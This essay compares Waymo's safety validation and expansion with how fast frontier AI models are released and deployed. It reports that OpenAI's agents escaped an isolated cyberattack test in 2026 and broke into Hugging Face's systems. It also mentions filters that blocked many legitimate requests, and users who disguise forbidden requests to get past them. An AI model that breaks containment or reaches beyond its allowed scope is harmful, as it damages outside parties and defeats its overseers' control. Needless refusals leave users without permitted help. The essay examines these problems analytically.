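When Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper, Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009. At that pace, it would have needed more than a thousand years to reach 275 million. They calculated that a larger fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20%, if it were close to the human rate, would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the 100 cars. Showing that the fleet was 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles.

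The time needed depends heavily on the size of the fleet. A contributor to the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, on a system safety mailing list, questioned the assumption of only 100 cars and calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a company can't put 100,000 driverless cars on the road just to test whether they are safe enough. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't "drive their way to safety" and would need other methods, such as simulation, scenario tests and limited pilots.

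Waymo's driverless mileage passed 275 million only in the summer of 2026. The table shows its growth alongside the number of deaths expected at the rate Kalra and Paddock used. The September 2025 figure comes from CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), the March 2026 figure from Waymo's *From the road* (2026), and the rest from the studies and company data already mentioned.

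| Driverless miles up to | Total | Deaths expected at the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 7.1 million | 0.1 |
| December 2024 | About 50 million | 0.5 |
| September 2025 | 127 million | 1.4 |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 1.9 |
| March 2026 | More than 220 million | 2.4 |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 3.0 |

At more than 4 million miles a week, Waymo would have reached 275 million miles in early July. But those miles have to be free of deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in at least two fatal crashes. NBC Bay Area reported one in San Francisco in January 2025, the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In September 2025, in Tempe, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian as it slowed to turn right. According to Boing Boing (2025), another vehicle then struck the fallen rider and drove off.

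With two deaths against an expected three, the record can't show whether Waymo is better or worse than human drivers on this measure. Under Kalra and Paddock's version of the formula that allows for failures, one death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and two raise it to about 578 million. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would reach 578 million around the end of 2027 if nobody else died in a crash involving its cars.

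The Tempe crash is counted even though another road user hit the Waymo car from behind, because the figure for human drivers also includes deaths of that kind. Leaving them out for Waymo would require leaving them out for human drivers too, which would lower p and raise the number of miles needed. The national figure is only a rough benchmark, since it covers rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's cars drive mainly on city streets. Waymo uses local benchmarks for its own comparisons.

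Waymo also keeps changing the driver, so its total mileage combines many versions of the software and several vehicles. By the time a company has enough miles to judge one version on deaths alone, it will probably have replaced that version. Waymo defends the pooling as normal in road-safety research and points out that most of those miles are recent. Still, the result describes a series of systems, and the newest one has the fewest miles.

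### Why injuries give an answer sooner

In Kalra and Paddock's figures, reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same rule requires about a seventieth of the distance. With p at 77 per 100 million miles, 3/p is 3.9 million miles, which Waymo had passed by the time of the first comparison at 7.1 million miles. That number also assumes no injuries, and Waymo has had some, but a large improvement takes far fewer miles to detect than a small one. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need 161 million miles to show 20% fewer injuries than human drivers, whereas Waymo's reduction was about 80%.

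By June 2026, Waymo had had about 180 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. That gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The IIHS, an outside group, needed only 50 million miles of data to find that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers did, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

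Injury rates are an imperfect proxy for death rates, because a system could avoid thousands of small collisions and still have a rare fault that kills. Waymo has tried to address this by simulating fatal crashes. Its researchers reconstructed crashes between human drivers in Chandler and replaced each driver with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about how the software handles the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers already cause, but they can't reveal new kinds that the software might cause.

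The need for proof can explain only part of the fifteen years, because Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, long before it could have shown from driverless miles that its cars hurt fewer people than human drivers do, let alone that they killed fewer. Waymo waited for enough indirect evidence to satisfy its own reviewers, not for the proof that Kalra and Paddock described.

### How Waymo decides that a car is ready

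Waymo published the framework for those reviews in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), shortly after the Phoenix opening. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out its current form, which has twelve acceptance criteria. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies these criteria before it moves into a new area, introduces a new vehicle or releases a software update that affects safety.

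Several of the criteria concern engineering. Reviewers check whether engineers have identified what could go wrong in the car, its software and the surrounding operation, and whether they have dealt with each hazard that exceeds its risk target. Other criteria cover cyberattacks and whether the system has passed the tests for each of its requirements. Where it hasn't, the reviewers assess the remaining risk and track it unless it is very low.

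A larger group concerns driving. For collision avoidance, Waymo simulates conflicts that other road users start, such as a car pulling out suddenly, and compares its software with a model of a sober human driver who is looking at the danger. This is a stricter standard than the average driver in crash statistics. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how engineers test the software for a new area. They assemble scenarios relevant to that area, run each candidate version of the software through them, and add up the collisions and serious injuries. They also report how the area differs from earlier ones and which scenarios are new.

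Another criterion requires a forecast of collisions per million miles at each level of severity, which reviewers compare with human rates. Because real collisions are scarce, the forecast also draws on near misses and on simulations of how events might have turned out. Other criteria cover traffic rules, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and cars that stop where they shouldn't or get stranded.

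The criterion for severe harm is the closest to Karpathy's problem. Reviewers look at how the software performs in situations that could badly injure someone, and how fast the company is still discovering new ones. If new ones keep turning up, there are probably more that nobody has found. But a low rate of discovery is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company that keeps driving the same streets will also find few new dangers.

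No formula combines the twelve results into one number. Favarò and colleagues, who work at Waymo, think the total risk can't currently be fully quantified, so reviewers combine measurements with expert judgement. Waymo's Safety Framework Steering Committee and Safety Board take part in the decision and are meant to keep the remaining risk within targets set beforehand.

The paper leaves out the numerical targets, for the stated reason that industry and regulators first have to agree on what to measure. Outsiders can therefore learn what Waymo examines but not how good a result has to be, or how close a release came to failing. The freeway service that Waymo suspended twice in 2026 had presumably passed this review.

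Liu and colleagues want an independent body to do the testing instead. In their scheme, a car first takes something like a driving licence test, with set manoeuvres at varying levels of danger. It then drives in simulated traffic where dangerous encounters happen far more often than in real life. The testers know how much more often, so they can correct for it and estimate the real crash rate. If they made one kind of encounter 1,000 times as common, each crash it caused would count as a thousandth of a crash. This method could estimate the crash rate from a manageable amount of simulated driving instead of billions of miles on the road, provided that the simulated drivers behave enough like real ones.

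## How fast are frontier models released, and is a release like opening a new city?

Waymo's reviewers have to approve every new area, new vehicle and safety-related software update. OpenAI and Anthropic also review their models before release, and each now releases a new model at or near the top of its range about every six to eight weeks.

The table lists those models from November 2025 to early December 2026. For OpenAI it covers the strongest model of each numbered version, and for Anthropic the two largest lines, Opus and Fable. It leaves out smaller and cheaper models. The dates up to June 2026 come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Most later dates come from OpenAI's list of its releases, Anthropic's *Announcements* and press reports. The date for Opus 5 is the day ARC Prize, which runs a well-known AI test, published the model's scores.

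| OpenAI | Released | Days since the last | Anthropic | Released | Days since the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Nov 13, 2025 | – | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 24, 2025 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 11, 2025 | 28 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 5, 2026 | 73 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Feb 5, 2026 | 56 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Apr 16, 2026 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 5, 2026 | 28 | Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | 42 |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 23, 2026 | 49 | Claude Fable 5 | Jun 9, 2026 | 12 |
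| GPT-5.6 | Jul 9, 2026 | 77 | Claude Opus 5 | Jul 24, 2026 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 3, 2026 | 56 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Sep 1, 2026 | 39 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Nov 17, 2026 | 75 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Sep 22, 2026 | 21 |
| | | | Claude Fable 5.2 | Nov 9, 2026 | 48 |

The median interval between releases is 56 days for OpenAI and about 44 for Anthropic. OpenAI's last three intervals are longer than most of its earlier ones, partly because it shelved a release planned for October. Anthropic has released models more frequently since the spring.

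These medians depend heavily on what counts as a release. If smaller and specialised models count, OpenAI's median falls to 22 days and Anthropic's is about three weeks, although the exact dates of two of Anthropic's smaller models are uncertain. Releases also tend to cluster. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a blog's summary of the companies' announcements, lists seven new models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI between November 9 and 18.

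OpenAI also changes its models between releases. Its *Model Release Notes* record that in early 2026 it twice shortened the time GPT-5.2 spent reasoning before it answered. It then found that it had also shortened one setting by accident, and restored it. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, less than four months after its release. Judging a single model is therefore at least as hard as judging one version of Waymo's software from pooled miles, because the model may be gone before anybody has studied much of its use.

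### Small steps and short leads

A new version number doesn't always mean a much stronger model. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 standard tests, or benchmarks, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That is about 2 points every eight weeks. The uncertainty range for a single model is much wider. Epoch puts GPT-5.4, for example, between 153.7 and 163.8.

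One release can therefore make a difference too small for the index to detect reliably, but the gains add up quickly. GPT-5.1 scored 149.8 in November 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored 158.6 five months later.

Epoch also measured how long each model stayed at the top of the index. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. These 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks and a maximum of 98 days.

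The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead "changed hands 17 times." That is a fair count of the models, but it overstates how often one company overtook another. For example, OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini at the top, and its o3-pro replaced its o3.

Some margins are also tiny. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points against 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro, the first time an Anthropic model had led since 2024. Epoch later revised its estimates and put GPT-5.5 Pro back in first by 0.3 points. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, and acknowledges that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

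### What happens before a release

After training a model, the developer tests what it can do, including things it shouldn't help people with, such as hacking or making weapons. The developer trains the model further and adds filters to block those uses. Outside organisations may also test it, and some customers try it early. The developer then usually publishes a system card, a long document that describes the tests and their results.

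OpenAI gave an unusually public account of this process for GPT-6 Astra. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, has a Critical level that requires stronger safeguards than the level below, High. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. It ran more tests and concluded that Astra had. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI published its conclusion on September 1 and began releasing the model two days later.

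OpenAI launched Astra 27 days after the public warning. Because of the finding, it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber abilities. But OpenAI decided for itself what the test results meant and which safeguards would be enough, just as Waymo does.

It is harder to find out how long outside evaluators get to test a model. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release, and that OpenAI was now giving some of them only days. One GPT-4 tester told the paper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 that spring. These reports are old for this field, and there is no regular public record of evaluation times to show what has happened since.

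Frequent releases don't prove that testing is short. A company could release a model every eight weeks and still test each one for six months, if it tested three or four at once. But models stay at the top for a median of seven weeks, so one that spent six months in testing would usually be several steps behind the best model by the time customers could use it.

Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 5 available on all its plans on June 30, 2026, and referred readers to the system card in the same post (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026)). Outsiders can therefore start checking the published evidence only when the public is already using the model. Waymo does no better on timing, and it doesn't publish its numerical targets, whereas system cards at least contain test results for a particular model.

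### Who gets a model first

Some models reach a limited group first. OpenAI initially gave GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations and planned to open it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, also with restricted access at first.

Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes how partners in Project Glasswing used the model to find and fix software flaws before its public release. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Epoch treats the timing as a sign that AI is finding flaws at scale. If so, the early access probably helped, because it gave the owners of at least some vulnerable software time to repair it before attackers had a similar tool.

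Anthropic has since turned this into a permanent division. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and only people in Anthropic's trusted access programmes can use Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). In the next version, Fable blocked most cybersecurity tasks, but cybersecurity professionals could apply for access to Mythos (Goel, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*). In August, OpenAI announced a comparable arrangement with two levels of access for approved defenders (OpenAI, *Changelog*).

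Other stages depend more on price. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol to several paid plans and to software developers on the same day (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). Six days later it began adding a version for ordinary conversation to paid ChatGPT accounts worldwide, but gave no date for people on the free plan or the cheapest paid one (Mynavi News, *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化*, 2026). This delay may give OpenAI a chance to notice problems, but customers can avoid it by paying more, and nothing in the announcement made the next stage depend on evidence from the last.

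A more basic difference is that Waymo enters a new city, such as Las Vegas, with a driving system that already has a record elsewhere, whereas a model release introduces a new system. When OpenAI replaces GPT-5.6 with GPT-6, the new model is used almost everywhere the old one was.

The closest AI equivalent to opening a new city would be allowing a new use of an existing model. For example, a developer might let a model give tax advice for a year before letting it file tax returns. The nearest real examples are the programmes for cyber defenders, but these also tend to start with new models.

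### Four ways to line up the timelines

Fifteen years is about a hundred times as long as eight weeks. That ratio compares the whole history of one technology with the time between two versions of another, so it is weak evidence of how cautious anybody was. At least four other comparisons would be fairer.

| What to compare | Waymo | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Start of research to first public product | 9 years 11 months | 5 years 5 months, or 6 years 11 months |
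| Average time between generations | About 3 years | About 1 year 8 months |
| Time for use to double | 6.6 months | 9.5 months |
| First public use with supervision to first public use without it | 3 years 6 months | 2 to 3 years |

Waymo took longer to get from research to product than language models did, but less than twice as long. Google started its self-driving car project in January 2009, and Waymo began charging for rides in December 2018, almost ten years later. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. That took about five and a half years, counting from June 2017, when Google researchers published the paper that introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's large language models, or about seven years, counting from OpenAI's founding in December 2015.

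Both starting points are debatable. People had worked on self-driving cars long before Google's project and on neural networks for language long before the transformer, and an earlier start for either side would change the ratio. The end points also differ, because Waymo's paid service was still small and supervised, while ChatGPT was open to the public in many countries from its first week.

ChatGPT could launch that early because people put up with its mistakes. It often invented facts, but they could ignore a bad answer or ask again. A taxi service that failed as often would have injured people within days. Much of the remaining gap therefore comes from how reliable each product had to be before anyone could sensibly use it, rather than from how patient the two companies were.

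**By version.** Waymo announced its sixth-generation hardware in August 2024, an average of about one generation every three years since 2009. OpenAI went from GPT-1 in June 2018 to GPT-6 in September 2026, or about one version every 20 months. OpenAI's pace is again a little less than twice Waymo's.

OpenAI's intermediate versions, such as GPT-5.4, have more in common with Waymo's software updates. Their frequency is hard to compare because Waymo doesn't publish a dated list like OpenAI's. Two cases give some evidence of how long a correction takes. Waymo's first freeway pause, over a software fault, lasted from May to the end of July 2026. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. The cases aren't equivalent, since restoring an old version is quicker than repairing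 a fault, but companies that run models on their own servers can undo a release quickly if they notice the problem.

Comparing the two by version is misleading because a Waymo update is supposed to make the car better at driving, while a new model may have abilities that none of its predecessors had, sometimes in the middle of a generation. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first public model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters in response. Waymo would presumably do a full review of a driving update that gave its cars a comparably new ability.

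Measured by growth in exposure, Waymo has expanded faster than ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, a year after it opened, and 1.2 billion in September 2026, doubling about every nine and a half months. Waymo's paid rides doubled faster than that between May 2024 and March 2026. The company's public figure hasn't changed since, which might suggest that rides stayed flat until September. Even if they did, rides doubled on average every eight and a half months between May 2024 and September 2026.

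Waymo has recently been expanding at least as fast as ChatGPT in relative terms, and people who praise its slow pace are thinking of its earlier years. ChatGPT is still far larger in absolute terms, with 2,400 weekly users for each of Waymo's weekly rides, and a user may have dozens of conversations in a week. Waymo has also never had a year like ChatGPT's first, when ChatGPT reached 100 million weekly users. At the same age, Waymo One was still a service with safety drivers near Phoenix.

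Scale also affects how often a rare fault appears. If a fault occurs once in a million uses, Waymo would encounter it about once a fortnight at 500,000 rides a week, and its engineers could study each case. At one conversation per user per week, ChatGPT would produce it 1,200 times a week. OpenAI could in principle learn about the fault far sooner, but many of the 1,200 people who encountered it in the first week might not realise that anything had gone wrong.

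**By the start of unsupervised operation.** Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually reads the answer before acting on it, so their role is a little like a safety driver's. A closer equivalent of a driverless car is an agent, an AI system that carries out a series of actions on a computer without a person approving each one. OpenAI and Anthropic began offering agents to the public in 2025. That September, OpenAI introduced GPT-5-Codex, a programming model that could work independently on longer tasks.

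By this measure, two to three years passed between ChatGPT's release and the first widely available agents. Waymo took a similar time, three and a half years, to go from its first public passengers, with a safety driver, to driverless rides for anyone in part of the Phoenix area. Of the four comparisons, this one is probably the most useful for thinking about safety, because both periods start and end with a change in who can catch a mistake.

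Waymo decided when the safety driver could leave, car by car and area by area, whereas an agent's user largely decides when to stop supervising it. One customer may supervise an agent closely while another customer of the same company hardly supervises it at all. Some people will approve whatever the agent proposes without reading it, much as Waymo's early testers stopped watching the road. A trained safety driver is also paid to pay attention, unlike a busy office worker with an agent running in another window.

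In September 2025, OpenAI added rules for agents to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Under these rules, an agent should stay within a scope agreed with the user and prefer reversible actions. The rules are sensible, and a good agent will follow them most of the time, but they depend on the agent's own conduct. Waymo, by contrast, could enforce the mapped boundary of its first driverless service itself.

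Waymo and AI agents differed even more in how they spread after launch. Twenty months after opening its driverless service in 2020, Waymo still offered driverless rides to the general public only around Phoenix. AI agents were available across much of the world almost from the start, and by November 2026 Anthropic was advertising that Fable 5.2 could coordinate more than 1,000 of them at once.

### Every place and many tasks at once

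However the dates are compared, a model still reaches far more places and kinds of work in its first weeks than a robotaxi does. In October 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 available to all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users, according to GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*. This was 34 days after the first outside customers got access to Astra, the first GPT-6 model. The later GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol also went into Microsoft's office software and GitHub's programming tools. A fault in such a model can affect a school essay in Brazil and a bank's code in Frankfurt on the same day.

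Waymo has a milder version of this problem, since its cars share software, and the construction-zone fault took them off freeways everywhere. But a bad update can't injure anyone in places where Waymo hasn't opened, and where it has, the update can only cause driving errors, not other kinds of mistakes such as giving someone the wrong dose of medicine.

Waymo limits where its cars drive, and AI developers can limit which tasks their models do, as with Fable's restrictions on cybersecurity. These limits are harder to enforce than Waymo's, because people disguise forbidden requests as innocent ones and keep trying until something works. Riders can't get a Waymo to drive to a city it doesn't serve this way. The filters also block legitimate work. Anthropic said that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1, so the earlier model must have blocked many. GeekWeek reports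 a slight rise in needless refusals for GPT-6.2 on difficult requests.

Some releases can't be undone. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Epoch lists it as having open weights, so anyone can download the numbers that make up the model and run it on their own machines. Z.ai can publish a better version, but it can't recall the copies people already have. Waymo, by contrast, owns or controls every car that runs its software.

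### Harm before release

A delay between training and release protects customers, but a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the outside world, but they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers and had no part in the test.

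Both AI and self-driving cars can hurt people before they go on sale, so harm during testing doesn't distinguish them. Uber's car killed a pedestrian during a test, and everyone who shared a road with Waymo's early cars was exposed to an experiment they hadn't agreed to.

The main difference is how quickly someone can step in. A safety driver could brake within seconds. The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI found only on July 20 that its agents had probably been responsible. The isolated test environment was meant to serve the same purpose as a safety driver, but when it failed, nobody at OpenAI was watching closely enough to take over.

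A test car is also in one place, and people nearby will notice if it crashes. Large numbers of AI agents can act on distant systems, and their developer may have to work out afterwards what they did. Testing for dangerous capabilities also requires letting agents attempt dangerous things, whereas most of a test car's miles are ordinary driving.

This weakens the case for letting research run at full speed and slowing down only the release. A longer wait before release would have kept GPT-6 Astra from customers for a few more months, but it would not have stopped the July attack. If the company had spent those months running similar tests behind the same barriers, the risk of another attack would have been higher.

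Anthropic has begun to treat the period right after training as a risk in itself. At the end of November, when it postponed training its next generation of models from November to January, it also announced an experimental rule. For the first 14 days after a new frontier model is trained, Anthropic's researchers may not use it to develop more powerful ones, according to The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*. The rule is meant to give people time to assess the new model before it speeds up work on its successor. Safety research is exempt, so a test like the one OpenAI was running in July could presumably still go ahead on the first day.

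## Will AI be slowed in the same way without anyone choosing it?

A new model can reach a billion people within weeks of its release, but it may take far longer to change how hospitals, banks or courts work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect such changes to take decades, and they explain why in *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but slowly. If they are right, people who want AI to move at Waymo's pace may get much of what they want without persuading any developer to wait.

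### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish several kinds of progress. A new method, such as the large language model, lets computers do more kinds of task. An application is a product built with that method. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use the product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require firms to reorganise and legislators to change the law. A model release is mainly progress in methods. The later stages have their own speed limits, which a better model does little to raise.

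Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, productivity statistics showed almost no benefit. Factory owners who installed electric power gained little until they rearranged their factories around production lines, which also meant organising, hiring and training workers differently.

Where mistakes can cause serious harm, safety also slows the building of applications. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved in a loop in which a better system produced better data, which then improved the system. AlphaZero surpassed every human player within a few hours. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades, including work before Google's project, because safety limits how much real driving can increase from one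 round to the next.

Suppose a company drives 1,000 miles with nobody at the wheel, spends a year reviewing the results, and then drives ten times as many miles, repeating the review after each round. It would need six years to reach a round of a billion miles. AlphaZero, by contrast, could play as many games of chess as its computers could handle, because its losses didn't injure anyone.

The comparison with AlphaZero overstates how much safety slowed Waymo. AlphaZero had a perfect simulator, since the rules of chess are complete and short, while Waymo's simulated traffic only approximates real drivers. Self-driving cars also had to wait for deep learning. The essay accounts for this by limiting its claim to tasks that are hard to simulate and in which errors have serious consequences. Progress on a task with only one of those properties might be much faster than it was on driving.

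Epic, which makes software for hospitals, offered a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This input predicts sepsis well in old records, because doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect sepsis. It is useless for warning doctors about a new patient, because they have already spotted the problem by the time they prescribe antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 systems that predict how individuals will behave or fare, such as who will commit another crime, and found that most still use decades-old statistical techniques.

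All of this depends on people's choices. The limits come partly from regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which supervises medical devices, and Narayanan and Kapoor want new rules wherever people find a new dangerous use for AI. They call their thesis a prescription as well as a prediction. In their account, AI developers don't have to be careful themselves, because many hospitals, insurers and officials are each careful for their own reasons.

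That care protects the people those institutions serve. A hospital, for example, can't use a tool that misses most cases of sepsis. But such care doesn't slow anyone who can tolerate mistakes, such as a criminal using a hacking tool that fails nine times out of ten.

A related problem with the thesis is that AI can cause harm before it is released. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter AI as Normal Technology and restated their view that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so the speed of development matters less than others think. Ten months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. If that test counts as deployment because the agents had tools and found a way to reach the outside world, then developers deploy every powerful model before they release it, and a hospital's caution in adopting AI can't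 prevent harm during testing.

### Is software more like driving or more like chess?

Karpathy and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued over this in October 2025. Karpathy said the gap between a demonstration and a product is widest where failure would do too much harm. He conceded that many jobs aren't like that, and neither is "vibe coding", in which people let an AI write a program and hardly check it. But he thought software that a business or its customers depend on is like driving and faces the same march of nines. One mistake in such software can expose millions of people's Social Security numbers, and he called the possible harm "almost unbounded".

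Patel added that the problem is worse for coding agents because they never stop writing. He put a human driver's error rate at about one mistake every seven years. If a coding agent made one mistake in seven years' worth of work but wrote as much as 100 programmers, it would make that mistake in less than four weeks. Karpathy agreed, and said that software is in some ways the harder problem, since driving is only one of thousands of things people do.

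Patel also had reasons to expect AI to spread faster than robotaxis. He suggested that today's models already have the perception and common sense that self-driving cars took years to acquire. If so, putting them to work in a new field might be like taking a finished self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. A car also has to react immediately, which probably limits the size of its model, whereas most office work is less urgent and can use a larger one. And a language model can serve another user with only some more computing time, while a robotaxi company may need another car to serve another customer.

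Karpathy doubted that the models were as general as Patel's first point required, but he accepted most of the rest. He said working with bits is "a million times easier" than working with anything physical, and he expected much faster adoption. He still thought law, insurance and public opinion would hold AI back. People have stopped driverless cars by putting traffic cones on them, and he expected AI in other fields to meet similar obstruction.

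Giving an AI model a new kind of work differs from opening Waymo's service in a new city. Waymo did open some later cities, such as San Diego, quickly, but it does the same job there as in Phoenix and knows what a crash looks like in either place. A model that moves from translating letters to preparing accounts makes different kinds of error, and its record in translation is weak evidence of how often they will occur. Cheap copies of the model don't help predict those errors. They lower the cost of serving the next customer, but they also pass on any fault in the model.

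Patel opened by asking why self-driving had taken a decade, and Karpathy objected that the work still wasn't finished. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself in 1986, and he would call the job finished only when people no longer need to learn to drive. He said Waymo had few cars because they weren't economical, and that the company had moved people to remote centres where passengers can't see them, rather than really removing the driver. He admitted that he knew nothing specific about Waymo's systems and was guessing about some of this. He thinks the approach taken by Tesla, his former employer, will scale better.

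A year later Waymo had grown a good deal, and he looks partly right. The service does depend on remote workers, but they advise cars that get stuck rather than secretly driving them. It is still unclear whether the business is profitable.

Patel asked whether slow adoption would mean that companies were building too many data centres. Karpathy recalled the telecommunications bubble of the late 1990s, when firms laid networks that people only needed years later, but he expected demand to absorb what AI companies were building. He disagreed with people who expected everything to happen within a year or two, some of whom he suspected of exaggerating to raise money.

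He himself forecast that useful AI "employees" would take about ten years. He told Patel that the problems seemed solvable but difficult, and that it felt like a decade to him after some 15 years of watching predictions fail. He relied on that intuition rather than a calculation from the march of nines, but driving had shaped the intuition, so his forecast isn't independent evidence that AI will resemble driving.

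### Does a decade's delay change anything?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, replied that ten years is not a long time. If AI that can do nearly any job arrives in 2035 instead of 2028, and then takes some years to spread, the world still "ends up in the same place". The delay gives people more time, which they might or might not use well. He thinks many people go from "this will be gradual" to "this will be fine" without noticing that the second doesn't follow from the first.

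That is a good reply to anyone who finds a slow forecast reassuring in itself. It is a weaker reason to ignore the delay, because a developer would need time to do what Waymo did. Ten years before December 2026, Waymo had not yet carried a member of the public without a human driver in regular service. A developer that released a model every eight weeks would release about 65 in a decade, and could learn a lot along the way if it set out to.

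Mowshowitz also disputed the ten-year estimate. Karpathy expects progress to continue at roughly its past rate, but Mowshowitz thought it very strange to expect the decade after 2025 to look like the one before it, since investment is far larger and AI already helps with AI research.

He compared self-driving cars to Covid-19 as it was in January 2020, still too rare to notice but growing exponentially. He estimated that Americans take about 100 million ride-hailing trips a week, and cited projections that Waymo would provide roughly 500,000 of them by the end of 2025 and perhaps 1.5 million by the end of 2026. Waymo reached 500,000 only in March 2026, and its fleet is probably still too small to provide anything near 1.5 million. One missed projection about one company is weak evidence about AI in general, but it does show that growth in the physical world can fall behind an exponential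 curve even when the technology works and the money is available.

Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who writes about AI, agrees in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* that Waymo's development was slow largely because each stage needed field trials. His favourite example is the night when Waymo's cars crowded into a parking lot and kept honking at one another, upsetting the people in the flats next door. If most AI develops this way, each generation has to be in wide use before anyone can learn what the next one needs. How fast customers adopt models would then matter much more than when the models are released.

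Newman also lists ways that believers in fast progress might say AI could avoid these delays. An AI might become extremely good at programming in the lab, without field trials, and some of that skill might carry over to other work. A flexible enough AI could fit into a company as it is, whereas companies had to rebuild their factories for electricity. A few bold adopters might also be enough to spread AI quickly. Uber grew while ignoring taxi rules, and a firm or country that ignores the usual precautions with AI could force more careful competitors to follow.

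Newman reduces the normal-technology view to one prediction and one choice. It predicts that nobody will find a quick route to an AI so general and intelligent that the old pattern stops applying, and it assumes that people will choose to keep humans in charge and keep paying for safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think business incentives will encourage that choice, since poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. But people could choose differently if the temptation grows, and Newman expects it to grow as AI becomes more capable.

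### Programmers went first

Programming is the first occupation where these views have been tested. When Karpathy spoke to Patel, he was using coding agents every day but thought agents couldn't yet do an employee's job. Four months later, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He was writing only about programming, so his estimate of a decade for everything else could still hold. Still, the change shows that a field can go from impressive demonstrations to daily use within a few months.

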